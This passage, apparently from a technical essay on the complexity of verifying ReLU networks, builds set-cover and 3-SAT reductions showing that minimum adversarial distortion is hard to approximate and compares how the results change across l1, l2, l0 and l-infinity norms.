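| Sum | Min, above 1 | 1.5 |
| Max | Sum, above n − 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Max | Min, above 1 | 2 |

The first row is the network from the previous section. In the second row, the inputs for the sets containing each element must add up to more than 1, so r0 equals t_f, the size of the smallest fractional cover. A linear program can compute t_f, so replacing only the outer sum with a min gate leaves an easy problem.

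In the third row, the shortfalls of the elements must add up to less than ε. Each element then belongs to a set whose input is above 1 − ε, and those sets form a cover, so r0 is at least (1 − ε)t0. It is also at most t0, because setting the inputs of any cover's sets to 1 meets the condition. In the example, let a and b be the largest and second-largest inputs, capped at 1. The sum over elements is 2a + b, which must exceed 2.9. Since a is at most 1, a + b must exceed 1.9. The point (1, 0.9, 0) is exactly on the boundary. As ε shrinks, r0 approaches t0, so these networks are hard to approximate even without the min gate, but no choice of ε makes the networks with an inner sum hard.

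This is because a minimum of concave functions is concave, as is a sum, so min gates and sums keep a convex adversarial region convex, while a maximum of concave functions need not be concave. For H in the three-set example, (1.1, 1.1, 0) and (0, 1.1, 1.1) are both adversarial, but their midpoint, (0.55, 1.1, 0.55), is not, because only one of its inputs exceeds 1.

The adversarial region of H is a union of pieces, one for each cover. The piece for a given cover consists of all points where the inputs of its sets exceed 1. That piece is convex, and its distance from the origin is the number of sets in the cover. The hard part is finding the nearest piece among many. For example, suppose there are 20 elements and each belongs to two sets that contain nothing else. Then there are 40 inputs and 2^20 (more than a million) covers from which no set can be dropped. All of those covers have 20 sets,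 so that instance is easy. In general their sizes differ, and finding the smallest is the set-cover problem.

### The networks that carry the gap

Most set-cover instances are not known to be hard, but Dinur and Steurer build hard ones from the kind of question-and-answer game described earlier. Their instances have one set for each possible answer to each of one player's questions, and each of these answers becomes an input to the network.

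If the original formula is satisfiable, one set per question is enough for a cover. The corresponding change raises one input for each question to just above 1 − 1/d and leaves the inputs for all the other answers at 0. With q questions, r0 is at most (1 − 1/d)q. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every cover has at least (1 − 4/D) ln m sets per question, where D is the number of parts in each partition and m is the number of elements in each block. So r0 is then at least

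(1 − 1/d)(1 − 4/D) q ln m.

The factor between the two cases is (1 − 4/D) ln m. To express it in terms of all n elements, Dinur and Steurer choose m = s^D, where s is the size of the game, and there are at most s blocks. Hence ln n is at most (1 + 1/D) ln m, and the gap is at least

(1 − 4/D)/(1 + 1/D) × ln n.

For D = 100 this is about 0.95 ln n. By these bounds, reaching the 0.99 ln n in the abstract of Weng and colleagues takes D = 499, which gives each block s^499 elements. This is polynomial in s because the exponent is fixed, but even a game of size 10 would give blocks of 10^499 elements. The proof therefore gives no hard network of practical size for the constant 0.99.

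### The greedy algorithm matches the bound

Because r0 is a known multiple of t0, the guarantee of the greedy algorithm carries over to these networks along with the hardness.

The greedy algorithm can run directly on the network. It starts from the all-zeros input and looks at the values v_i. At each step it raises to 1 the input that turns the largest number of the remaining v_i positive, and it stops when all of them are positive. The inputs it has raised correspond to a greedy cover. If there are g of them, then t0 ≤ g ≤ (ln n + 1)t0, and lowering each of them to just above 1 − 1/d keeps the point adversarial. This gives an upper bound on the distortion,

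r0 ≤ (1 − 1/d)g ≤ (ln n + 1) r0,

and an attack that finds a point essentially that close. Dividing the upper bound by ln n + 1 turns it into a certified lower bound with the same guarantee.

In the earlier instance with 2,046 elements, the greedy algorithm uses ten sets when two are enough. There are 12 sets, so r0 is 11/12 × 2, or about 1.83. The greedy algorithm finds adversarial points at a distance of about 9.17, five times the minimum. The guaranteed factor for 2,046 elements is about 8.62, so the certified lower bound is 9.17/8.62, or about 1.06.

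Linear programming also gives a certificate, often a better one, as it does for the on/off network. The certificate is (1 − 1/d)t_f, which is within a factor of 1 + ln s of r0, where s is now the number of elements in the largest set. In the three-set example, this bound is 2/3 × 1.5 = 1, and the true distortion is 4/3. Dividing the greedy bound by ln 3 + 1 gives only about 0.64.

Both methods need either the values v_i inside the network or the connections that show which sets contain each element. The output alone is of little use to the greedy algorithm. When all inputs are 0 or 1, the output stays at −1/d until every element is covered, regardless of how many are uncovered.

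## How many neurons and layers the reduction needs

Theorem 3.1 states its approximation factor in terms of the number of neurons, but the factor from set cover that its proof uses is (1 − ε) ln n, where n is the number of elements. Weng and colleagues do not discuss the difference. They create one hidden node for each set, one for each element and an output node, and treat maximum and minimum as the nodes' activation functions. A ReLU network does not have these activation functions, so we have to build each maximum and minimum from ReLU units and count those units.

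### Counting the gates

The max gate from the previous section, max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b), needs one ReLU, and so does the min gate, min(a, b) = b − max(0, b − a).

To find the largest of k values, we can arrange these gates like a knockout tournament, which takes k − 1 gates in log₂ k rounds, rounded up. Let I be the sum of the sizes of all the sets. Computing all the v_i takes I − n max gates, and computing the output from them takes n − 1 min gates, for a total of I − 1. The first layer, which computes the t_j, adds 2d units. Since no set has more than n elements, I is at most nd.

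In a network that strictly alternates between affine maps and ReLUs, the value b must also pass through the ReLU layer before the next affine map can add it back. Because b may be negative, this takes two more units, using the identity b = max(0, b) − max(0, −b). A gate therefore needs three units, and a value carried unchanged through a round needs two. The total number of units is still at most of order nd. The number of hidden layers is at most 1 + log₂ d + log₂ n, with each logarithm rounded up, which gives at most 31 layers for 1,000 sets and a million elements.

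In the three-set example, the first hidden layer has 6 units, and the three max gates in the second layer have 9. Finding the minimum of the three resulting values takes two more layers. The first of these has 5 units, with 3 for a gate that finds the minimum of two values and 2 to carry the third value forward. The second has 3 units, which find the final minimum. In total, the network has 23 units in four hidden layers.

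### From ln n to ln N

If the instance has d = n^b sets and N is about nd, then ln N is about (1 + b) ln n, so a factor of ln n is about (ln N)/(1 + b).

| Number of sets | ReLU units, roughly | The factor ln n in terms of N |
|---|---|---|
| √n | n^1.5 | 0.67 ln N |
| n | n² | 0.5 ln N |
| n² | n³ | 0.33 ln N |

If the hard instances have as many sets as elements, the 0.99 ln n in the abstract would shrink to about 0.5 ln N. The theorem would still rule out every constant factor, but the abstract's constant in front of the logarithm would be wrong.

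The hard set-cover instances have very few sets relative to their number of elements. In Moshkovitz's reduction, the elements are divided into blocks, and the size of a block is about the number of blocks raised to the power 1/α. As α approaches zero, the constant in front of the logarithm approaches 1 and the blocks grow, but the number of sets remains polynomial in the size of the game.

In Dinur and Steurer's construction, a game of size s gives blocks of s^D elements each, where D is the number of parts in each partition. There are at most s questions and at most s answers to each, so the number of sets, d, is at most s². The number of elements, n, is at least s^D, so d is at most n^(2/D). With D = 100 and s = 100, for example, there are at least 10^200 elements and at most 10,000 sets.

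This is enough to restate the theorem in terms of N. The gap between the two cases is at least (1 − 4/D) ln(s^D), which equals (D − 4) ln s. The number of elements is at most s^(D+1), so N is at most a constant times s^(D+3), and for large instances the gap is at least about

(D − 4)/(D + 3) × ln N.

The fraction approaches 1 as D grows. It is 0.93 at D = 100 and reaches 0.99 at a D of about 700, compared with 499 when we count elements. So for every fixed ε > 0, approximating the minimum adversarial distortion to within a factor of (1 − ε) ln N is NP-hard. Theorem 3.1 is correct with n as the number of neurons, although its proof leaves out the reason.

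Under the same formulas, the instances grow quickly. The bound on the gap is zero at D = 4. At D = 5, a game of size 1,000 gives a gap of at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and blocks of 10^15 elements. For the same game, going from D = 7 to D = 8 adds another 6.9 to the bound and multiplies the size of every block by 1,000. These figures exclude the growth from turning a 3-SAT formula into a suitable game, which raises the formula's length to a further power.

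### One hidden layer is enough

The reduction does not need even the small depth of log d + log n. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), the earlier hardness proof for exact verification with one hidden layer needed more outputs than inputs, while the proof by Weng and colleagues needed only one output but many layers. The 2024 paper proves hardness with both one hidden layer and one output. For these networks, checking that the output never exceeds a given threshold is coNP-hard, so finding a violation is NP-hard. This holds on any region that contains an open set.

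That result is about exact answers. A network with one hidden layer can also carry the whole logarithmic gap. The construction below and its proof do not come from a published paper. The letter H, which stood for the shortened max–min function, now stands for

H(y) = 1/4 − Σ_i max(0, 1 − c_i) − d Σ_j B(y_j),

where c_i is again the sum of y_j over the sets in T_i, and

B(z) = max(0, z) − 2 max(0, z − 1/2) + max(0, z − 1).

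B rises from 0 at z = 0 to 1/2 at z = 1/2, falls back to 0 at z = 1, and is 0 everywhere else. The first sum in H penalises elements whose sets have too little total weight, and the second penalises fractional inputs. The given input x is again all zeros, where H = 1/4 − n.

Suppose H(y) is positive. Since H(y) equals 1/4 minus a sum of nonnegative penalties, that sum is less than 1/4.

- The tents add up to less than 1/(4d). Each y_j is therefore either small, meaning below 1/(4d), or large, meaning above 1 − 1/(4d).
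- Each c_i is above 3/4. If all the inputs for the sets containing element i were small, they would add up to less than d × 1/(4d) = 1/4. At least one of them must therefore be large.

So the sets with large inputs form a cover. There are at least t0 of them, and the distance from x to y is more than (1 − 1/(4d)) t0. In the other direction, setting the inputs of a smallest cover to 1 and the rest to 0 removes every penalty and gives H = 1/4 at distance t0. Therefore

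(1 − 1/(4d)) t0 ≤ r0 ≤ t0.

We can tighten the lower bound. For a large input below 1, the tent equals 1 minus the input, and all the tents sum to less than 1/(4d). The distance is therefore more than t0 − 1/(4d), however many sets the cover has, and rounding r0 up to a whole number gives t0.

The network has one unit for each element and three for each set, so N = n + 3d. In the three-set example, N is 12.

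| Input | Penalty for elements | Penalty for fractions | H | Distance from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | −2.75 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | −0.75 | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 4.5 | −4.25 | 1.5 |
| (1, 15/16, 0) | 1/16 | 3/16 | 0 | 1.9375 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 |

The fractional cover, which made the on/off network fail on real inputs, now has the lowest output in the table. The point in the fourth row is on the edge of the adversarial region, and no closer point is on that edge, so r0 = 1.9375.

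Each tent needs its third unit because an attacker can push an input past 1, where B would otherwise be negative and the penalty would become a reward. At (1.3, 0, 0), the output without the third unit would be 0.25 − 1 + 0.9 = 0.15, and one set would seem to cover all three elements. If the inputs must stay between 0 and 1, as pixel values do, the third unit is always 0 and we can leave it out, which reduces the count to n + 2d.

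On the hard instances, 3d is negligible compared with n when D is above 2, so ln N and ln n are almost equal. The gap in terms of N is therefore the same as the gap Dinur and Steurer prove in terms of the number of elements, and D = 499 is again enough for a constant of 0.99, apart from a loss that vanishes as the instances grow. An approximation factor of β for r0 gives a factor of at most β/(1 − 1/(4d)) for t0, which is about 0.25% larger than β for 100 sets.

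### Which units make the problem hard

The previous section traced the difficulty to the max gates, because sums and min gates keep the adversarial region convex. H has no max gates, but its units max(0, y_j − 1/2) act like max gates because they have the positive weight 2d in the output, and a positive multiple of a ReLU is the larger of zero and a linear function. All the other units have negative weights, so their contributions to the output are concave.

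The number p of hidden units with positive outgoing weights limits how hard a network with one hidden layer can be. For each of these units, we can choose either zero or the linear function. F is the largest of the 2^p concave functions that result, so its adversarial region is a union of at most 2^p convex pieces. Finding the nearest point of each piece takes one linear program, so computing r0 takes about 2^p linear programs, which is one when p = 0 and about a million when p = 20. For H, p equals d, and the search amounts to trying every collection of sets.

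Without a hidden layer there is nothing to search. The network is a single affine function F(y) = w·y + b, and the cheapest way to raise it in ℓ1 is to put the whole change into the coordinate with the largest weight. This gives

r0 = −F(x) / max_j |w_j|.

For F(y) = y1 + 3y2 − 6 at the origin, r0 is 6/3 = 2. Weng and colleagues replace each ReLU with linear bounds, then compute their certified bounds with the general version of this formula, which covers every ℓp norm with p at least 1. A one-line formula therefore solves the problem when there are no hidden layers, but the problem becomes NP-hard with the first one.

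### Allowing more than polynomial time

P ≠ NP rules out polynomial-time algorithms but not one that takes n^(log n) steps. For Corollary 3.2, Weng and colleagues instead assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that, for some δ > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with v variables in O(2^(δv)) time. Trying every assignment takes about 2^v steps, so under ETH a faster algorithm can reduce the exponent by at most a constant factor.

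The corollary follows from the size of the set-cover instances. A standard lemma lets us assume that the formula's length L is proportional to v. Moshkovitz's reduction turns the formula into an instance of size n = L^(k/α), for some constant k, that is hard to approximate within a factor of (1 − α) ln n. Let c = α/k, so n^c = L. An algorithm that achieved this factor in 2^o(n^c) time would decide 3-SAT in 2^o(L) time, which contradicts ETH. The extra ReLU units only change the constant k.

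Since c is proportional to α, the bound on the running time weakens as the factor approaches ln n, and the matching algorithm mentioned earlier shows that this is unavoidable. A simple version of it runs the greedy algorithm until at most n^α elements remain uncovered, which takes at most (1 − α) t0 ln n + 1 sets. It then finds the smallest cover of the remaining elements exactly, by working through all subsets of them. That adds at most t0 sets and takes about 2^(n^α) steps, up to a polynomial factor. The total is at most

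((1 − α) ln n + 2) t0.

With a million elements, the greedy guarantee is a factor of 14.8. For α = 1/4, the exact stage handles at most 31 elements, or about two billion subsets, and the guarantee improves to 12.4. For α = 1/2, the guarantee would be 8.9, but the exact stage would involve 2^1,000 subsets. Because r0 is a known multiple of t0 in the max–min network, the same guarantees apply to its minimum distortion. They do not apply to ReLU networks in general, which may have no corresponding set-cover instance.

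This algorithm also limits what Corollary 3.2 can mean in practice. For the factor 0.99 ln n, α is 0.01, so c can be at most about 0.01. But 2^(n^0.01) is smaller than n for every n from 3 up to about 10^300. The corollary describes growth at sizes far beyond any physical network, and it can't be used to estimate how long a verifier would take on a network with a million neurons.

### Depth, width and the number of inputs

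The one-hidden-layer network is very wide, but we can also make the max–min network narrow and deep. Its first layer replaces negative inputs with zero. Each later layer carries the d inputs, a running maximum for the current element, a running minimum over the finished elements, and one unit for the current gate. The width is therefore d + 3 and the depth is about I + n. This construction cannot get much narrower, because it has to keep all d inputs until it has processed the last element.

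*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by using a single real input between 0 and 1. The base-4 digits of that number encode a 3-SAT assignment, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For two variables, "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The gap between the two digits matters because a ReLU network is continuous. A function that reads the first digit can equal 1 up to 1/2 and 3 from 3/4 onwards, and rise in between, where no number encodes an assignment. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the digit brings the next digit to the front. The network goes through the digits once for each clause and records whether the clause is satisfied.

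As with set cover, most real inputs represent no valid choice. To identify the valid ones, the reduction uses a map that sends x to 4x − 1 between 1/4 and 1/2, to 4x − 3 from 3/4 upwards, and to 1 everywhere else. For v variables, applying the map v times gives 0 exactly at the 2^v valid numbers. For two variables, these are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. Because the map has jumps, the network uses a continuous version with very steep slopes, and an additional stage corrects the few false zeros that this version introduces.

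Bournez and colleagues prove in this way that exact verification is NP-complete for networks of width 4 with one real input. At width 1 it takes polynomial time, because a width-1 network with L hidden layers computes a monotone function with at most 2L + 2 linear pieces. The minimum distortion of such a network is also easy to find, since the adversarial region is a single interval and r0 is the distance to its nearer end. The complexity at widths 2 and 3 remains open for arbitrary inputs between 0 and 1.

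The steep slopes require extreme precision. With 10 variables and 10 clauses, the steep parts of the map are 4^−332 wide, or about 10^−200. Writing this width takes 664 binary digits, which is acceptable in a polynomial-time reduction but impossible in the number formats people use to train networks. The weights in H, by comparison, are never larger than 2d.

The reduction needs depth when the network has only one input. A layer of width w can multiply the number of linear pieces by at most w + 1, so L layers produce at most (w + 1)^L pieces. For any fixed L, this is polynomial in the width, and we can check the pieces one at a time. The width-4 construction is hard because its depth grows with the product of the numbers of variables and clauses. The set-cover network H needs only one hidden layer because it has many inputs.

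More generally, for any fixed depth and fixed number of inputs d, the number of linear regions is polynomial in N, and solving a linear program in each region gives r0 exactly. The degree of the polynomial grows with d, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that such growth is unavoidable for closely related questions. One such question is whether a network with two hidden layers ever has a non-zero output. Under ETH, no algorithm answers it in time ρ(d) · M^o(d), where M is the number of bits in the network's description and ρ can be any function.

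Bournez and colleagues also prove an inapproximability result for width 4, but it concerns the network's minimum output rather than its minimum distortion. For a formula with m clauses and any constant η > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish a minimum output of 0 from one of at least (1/8 − η)m. The gap comes from a theorem of Johan Håstad on the largest number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy. Finding a network's most extreme output is a different problem from finding the distance to the nearest adversarial point, and H shows that the first can be easy when the second is hard. The maximum output of H is 1/4 for every set-cover instance, and the all-ones input always attains it, yet the distance to the nearest input with a positive output is as hard to approximate as set cover.

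## What changes when the change is measured in another norm

So far we have measured every distance on a set-cover network in the ℓ1 norm. We now keep the same max–min network for real inputs and measure the same changes in other norms. A point y is adversarial exactly when the sets with y_j > 1 − 1/d form a cover, and this condition doesn't depend on the norm. The calculations below for other norms do not come from a published paper.

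### The general formula

For a finite p of at least 1, the ℓp size of a change adds up the pth powers of the absolute changes and takes the pth root. An adversarial point has at least t0 coordinates above 1 − 1/d, so its distance from the origin is more than (1 − 1/d) t0^(1/p). Raising the inputs of a smallest cover to just above 1 − 1/d gets as close to that distance as we like. Therefore

r0 = (1 − 1/d) t0^(1/p).

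Taking the p-th root shrinks the ratio between the minimum distortions of different instances. If two instances have the same number of sets and their smallest covers have sizes 10 and 70, their minimum distortions differ by a factor of 7 in ℓ1 but only about 2.65 in ℓ2. If a polynomial-time algorithm approximates the minimum distortion r0 in ℓp to within a factor β, then dividing its bound by 1 − 1/d and raising the result to the power p approximates the smallest cover size t0 to within β^p. Unless P = NP, β^p cannot be as small as (1 − ε) ln n, so the reduction rules out approximating r0 to within a factor of ((1 − ε) ln n)^(1/p).

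| Norm | r0 | Three-set example | Hard factor at n = 1,000,000, ignoring ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | t0 | 2 | 13.8 |
| ℓ1 | (1 − 1/d) t0 | 4/3 | 13.8 |
| ℓ2 | (1 − 1/d) √t0 | 0.94 | 3.7 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 − 1/d | 2/3 | None |

The ℓ2 factor still grows without limit, so the reduction also rules out approximation within any constant factor in ℓ2. But the factor grows very slowly, so although ln n passes 10 at about 22,000 elements, its square root doesn't pass 10 until about 10^43.

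The factor is smaller partly because it applies to the ℓ2 distance rather than its square. The squared distance is a known multiple of t0, so approximating it is as hard as approximating set cover. These networks cannot give a stronger result in ℓ2, because the greedy algorithm achieves a factor of (ln n + 1)^(1/p) on them in ℓp. In the earlier instance with 2,046 elements, the adversarial points it finds are five times as far away as the nearest ones in ℓ1, about 2.24 times as far in ℓ2, and equally far in ℓ∞.

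### Counting the changed inputs

The ℓ0 norm counts how many inputs change and ignores the size of each change. An adversarial point has at least t0 non-zero coordinates, and setting the inputs of a smallest cover to 1 changes exactly t0 inputs. So r0 = t0, and the hardness result holds with the full factor of (1 − ε) ln n.

In this norm the simplest network already works. The on/off network failed on real inputs because an attacker could save distance by using fractions, but a fractional change counts as much as a whole one in ℓ0. Take the function

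v_1 + … + v_n − n + 1, with v_i = min(1, c_i),

where c_i is again the sum of the inputs for the sets that contain element i. If this is positive, every v_i must be above zero, since none of them exceeds 1. Every element then belongs to a set with a positive input, so the changed inputs include a cover. The network has one hidden layer with a single ReLU unit per element, so N = n.

In the three-set example, the point (1, η, 0) is at an ℓ1 distance of about 1, but it changes two inputs, and t0 is 2. In the instance with 1,023 sets, the ℓ1 distance is about 2 and the ℓ0 distance is 10. The adversarial region is convex and does not depend on the norm. A linear program can find its nearest point in ℓ1, but the number of changed inputs is not a convex function. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each change one input, while their midpoint changes two.

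Research on explanations studies the same quantity, which Barceló and colleagues call the "minimum change required" and define for on/off inputs, where ℓ0 and ℓ1 coincide. They prove the hardness result for ReLU networks described earlier, and also that the quantity is easy to compute for decision trees. El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2022), in *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks*, show that the exact problem remains NP-complete for monotone networks, whose output never falls when an input rises. Their proof uses nearly the same set-cover network, with step functions in place of ReLUs. They state only the exact result, but the number of flipped inputs in their reduction equals the size of the cover, so the logarithmic factor carries over to their problem.

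El Harzli and colleagues also resolve the puzzling polynomial-time entry for monotone classifiers in the table by Artelt and colleagues. The entry cites *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021), and El Harzli and colleagues confirm that the algorithms in that paper are designed only for the weaker goal of finding an explanation with no unnecessary feature.

El Harzli and colleagues wrongly claim that a greedy algorithm finds the smallest change in polynomial time if the activation functions are continuous, as ReLU is. Their algorithm ranks the inputs once, by how far each one moves the output on its own, and then changes them in that order until the decision flips. For example, if a network computes max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and ignores a third input, then starting from all zeros, no single input moves the output, so all three tie. The algorithm may then change the third input first and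 return three inputs when two are enough. The claim would also imply P = NP, because the set-cover network can be built using only the capped unit min(1, max(0, z)), which meets their conditions.

### How well the count can be approximated

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that, for neural networks in general, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest set of features whose change flips the network's decision to within any bounded factor, let alone a logarithmic one, unless P = NP. Such an algorithm would have to return a valid set whenever one exists, and deciding whether one exists is already NP-hard.

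The set-cover networks are hard for a different reason. Raising every input always flips their decision, so finding an adversarial point is trivial, but finding one that changes few inputs is hard. Any known adversarial point is within a factor of d of the minimum, because it changes at most d inputs and every adversarial point changes at least one. In practice such a point is often available, because anyone with a labelled dataset can usually find an example that the network puts in another class. For them, the logarithmic bound from set cover is more relevant than the result of Bassan and colleagues.

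Bassan and colleagues also study a version that averages over a dataset. The goal is to find the fewest features that, when redrawn at random, change the prediction often enough on average. If the features are independent, a greedy algorithm comes within a factor proportional to the logarithm of the dataset's size. As in set cover, this works because each addition helps less when more have already been chosen.

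Artelt and colleagues rule out approximation within even an exponential factor for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and on/off inputs, but for a different objective. They minimise a prediction error plus a user-chosen λ times the cost of the change. The objective can be as small as λ times a modest cost if some input gives exactly the requested prediction, but otherwise the error remains however small λ is. A tiny λ therefore makes the ratio between the two cases enormous. The result does not imply an exponential factor for minimising the number of changed inputs when an adversarial point is already known, since that factor is at most d.

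### Why the reduction fails in ℓ∞

The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any single input, so raising every input to 1 gives the same distortion as raising one. All set-cover networks with d inputs therefore have r0 = 1 − 1/d, regardless of the size of the smallest cover. An algorithm can compute this number from d alone, so the reduction doesn't show that the minimum distortion is hard to approximate in ℓ∞.

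The max–min network is monotone because each t_j never decreases as its input rises, and taking maxima and minima preserves this property. The ℓ∞ ball of radius r around x is a cube whose upper corner, where every input has risen by r, is at least as large in every coordinate as any other point in the cube. The output therefore reaches its maximum at that corner, so evaluating the network once there decides whether the cube contains an adversarial point.

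Bisection then finds r0. The output is positive at the all-ones input, so r0 is at most 1. Each evaluation halves the interval that contains r0, and twenty evaluations determine it to within about a millionth. The same method works for monotone networks of any size and needs only the network's output. It also works if some inputs can only lower the output, because the worst corner is still known in advance.

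The ℓ1 ball has no such corner. In the three-set example, an attacker whose changes can total at most 2 has to choose which inputs to change, and in larger instances that choice is the set-cover problem. Ensembles of decision stumps show the same contrast. A decision stump compares one feature with a threshold and outputs one of two numbers, and an ensemble adds the outputs of many stumps. In ℓ∞ each feature has its own limit, so an attacker can choose the worst value for each feature separately. In ℓp with finite p the features share one limit, and *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) proves, by a reduction from the knapsack problem, that exact verification is then NP-complete. The norm can also matter in other ways. For nearest-neighbour classifiers with continuous inputs, Artelt and colleagues list the minimum-change problem as NP-complete in ℓ1 but polynomial in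 ℓ2.

Converting between norms does not give a result for ℓ∞, because the ℓ1 size of a change can be anywhere from one to d times its ℓ∞ size. The conversion can therefore lose a factor of d, which is more than the gap in set cover.

The one-hidden-layer network H from the previous section is not monotone, since its penalty for fractions rises and then falls as an input increases, but it doesn't prove hardness in ℓ∞ either. Every adversarial point of H has at least one input above 1 − 1/(4d), and the all-ones input is always adversarial, so r0 in ℓ∞ lies between 1 − 1/(4d) and 1. With 100 sets, always answering 0.9975 therefore approximates r0 to within about 0.25%.

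A hardness proof for ℓ∞ needs a network where raising the same input can help the attacker in one part of the network and hurt in another, and where this conflict changes the distance by more than a negligible amount. The next section describes a 3-SAT network with both properties.

### How other papers describe the theorem

The distinction matters because much work on image classifiers uses ℓ∞. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), lists the best certified accuracies on three standard image datasets. It includes ℓ∞ results for all three but ℓ1 results for only two. The ℓ1 results all come from methods based on randomized smoothing, which certify a classifier that combines a network's answers on many noisy copies of an image. Reluplex also works in ℓ∞ and needs an extension for ℓ1.

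The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms describe very different attacks on an image. A common ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, is 8/255, which lets each of the 3,072 input values move by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Moving all of them by the full 8 levels gives an ℓ1 distance of about 96, while the ℓ1 radii in the survey's table for the same dataset are 1 and 2.

Weng and colleagues specify the ℓ1 norm in the abstract, the list of contributions and the theorem. But they don't name a norm in the overview of their results or in a sentence of the introduction, where they also state that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum adversarial distortion to within the logarithmic factor. Someone who read only those two statements would reasonably assume that the result covers ℓ∞.

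Later papers differ in how they cite the hardness results. Artelt and colleagues state the theorem correctly, with the ℓ1 norm. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) extends the certified bounds to activation functions other than ReLU. The bounds already covered every ℓp norm with p at least 1. The paper's introduction cites only the NP-completeness of the exact problem, so it doesn't have to specify the norm used in the hardness-of-approximation theorem.

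Li and colleagues write, without specifying a norm, that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a constant fraction of the radius that an exact verifier would certify. Their source is evidently the 2018 paper by Weng and colleagues, since they also list it under two families of methods that match that paper's two algorithms. Their survey covers ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The theorem supports their claim directly for ℓ1, and the square-root factor above is enough to extend it to ℓ2, but the claim for ℓ∞ needs a different proof.

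## A 3-SAT network for which no factor can be guaranteed

The set-cover networks are easy in ℓ∞ because raising an input never hurts the attacker. Networks built from 3-SAT formulas lack this property because a variable can appear as "a" in one clause and as "not a" in another, so raising its input helps satisfy the first clause but makes the second harder to satisfy. The attacker must therefore choose a direction for every input, which is hard even in ℓ∞.

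The 3-SAT networks give a much stronger result than set cover does. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any finite approximation factor for the minimum adversarial distortion of general ReLU networks, in either ℓ1 or ℓ∞.

### Four ReLU units per clause

The network comes from Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. Take a formula with v variables and m clauses, each containing exactly three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. A literal's value ℓ is x if it is the variable itself and 1 − x if it is the negation. A clause whose literals have the values ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ3 contributes

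(2/3) [max(0, ℓ1 − 1/2) + max(0, ℓ2 − 1/2) + max(0, ℓ3 − 1/2)] − max(0, L − 1/3),

where L is the average of the three values. The output g(x) is the sum over all clauses, so the network has one hidden layer with 4m units.

With on/off inputs, every true literal adds 1/3, and the last unit subtracts 1/3 for each true literal after the first. A clause therefore contributes 1/3 if it is true and 0 if it is false. For the clause "a or b or c", some inputs give:

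| Input (a, b, c) | Three literal units | Last unit | Clause value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| (0.9, 0, 0) | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

The last row sets every input to 1/2, which broke the original *Reluplex* reduction by seeming to satisfy every formula. In this network, it does worse than an input that makes the clause false.

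Let u* be the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. Soltanalian proves that the maximum of g over the unit box, where every input lies between 0 and 1, is exactly

(m − u*)/3.

Two small formulas on three variables illustrate this. The first contains all eight clauses formed by negating or not negating each variable. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false (a = b = c = 0 fails "a or b or c", for instance), so u* = 1 and the maximum is 7/3. The second formula replaces "a or b or c" with a repeat of one of the other clauses. The assignment a = b = c = 0 now satisfies every clause, so the maximum is 8/3. Soltanalian also built the networks for 18 random formulas with up to 47 clauses and maximised them with an integer-programming solver. The resulting maxima matched the predicted values up to rounding error.

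### Why fractions don't help

Inputs of 0 and 1 can't give more than (m − u*)/3, so it remains to show that fractional inputs can't either. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1, with 1/2 rounded up, never lowers the output. The published proof sums the effects over all clauses, but a shorter argument works one clause at a time.

Suppose first that the rounded assignment makes a clause false. Then each of its literals had a value of at most 1/2 before rounding, so the three literal units were all 0. The last unit can only subtract, so the clause contributed at most 0, and after rounding it contributes exactly 0.

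Now suppose that the rounded assignment makes the clause true, so that it contributes 1/3 after rounding. For any ℓ between 0 and 1, (2/3) max(0, ℓ − 1/2) is at most ℓ/3, because 2ℓ − 1 is at most ℓ. The three literal units together therefore contributed at most L, and the whole clause contributed at most

L − max(0, L − 1/3) = min(L, 1/3),

which is at most 1/3. No clause loses value, so neither does the sum.

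### From the largest output to the smallest change

Soltanalian's identity concerns the network's largest output. Finding that output is a different problem from finding the nearest adversarial point, as seen with the narrow networks of Bournez and colleagues and the one-hidden-layer set-cover network. The derivation from the first problem to the second is short, but it is new here and does not appear in Soltanalian's paper.

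The identity holds only inside the unit box, so the first step is to stop an attacker from leaving it. In the unsatisfiable eight-clause formula, the input (3, 0, 0) gives an output of 16/3, more than twice the maximum inside the box. To prevent this, we pass each input through

max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1),

which leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns anything lower into 0 and turns anything higher into 1. This adds a second hidden layer with two units per variable. With x̄ for the clamped inputs, let

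F(x) = g(x̄) − m/3 + 1/6.

The given input is the centre of the box, where every coordinate is 1/2. Each clause contributes −1/6 at this point, so F = 1/6 − m/2, which is negative.

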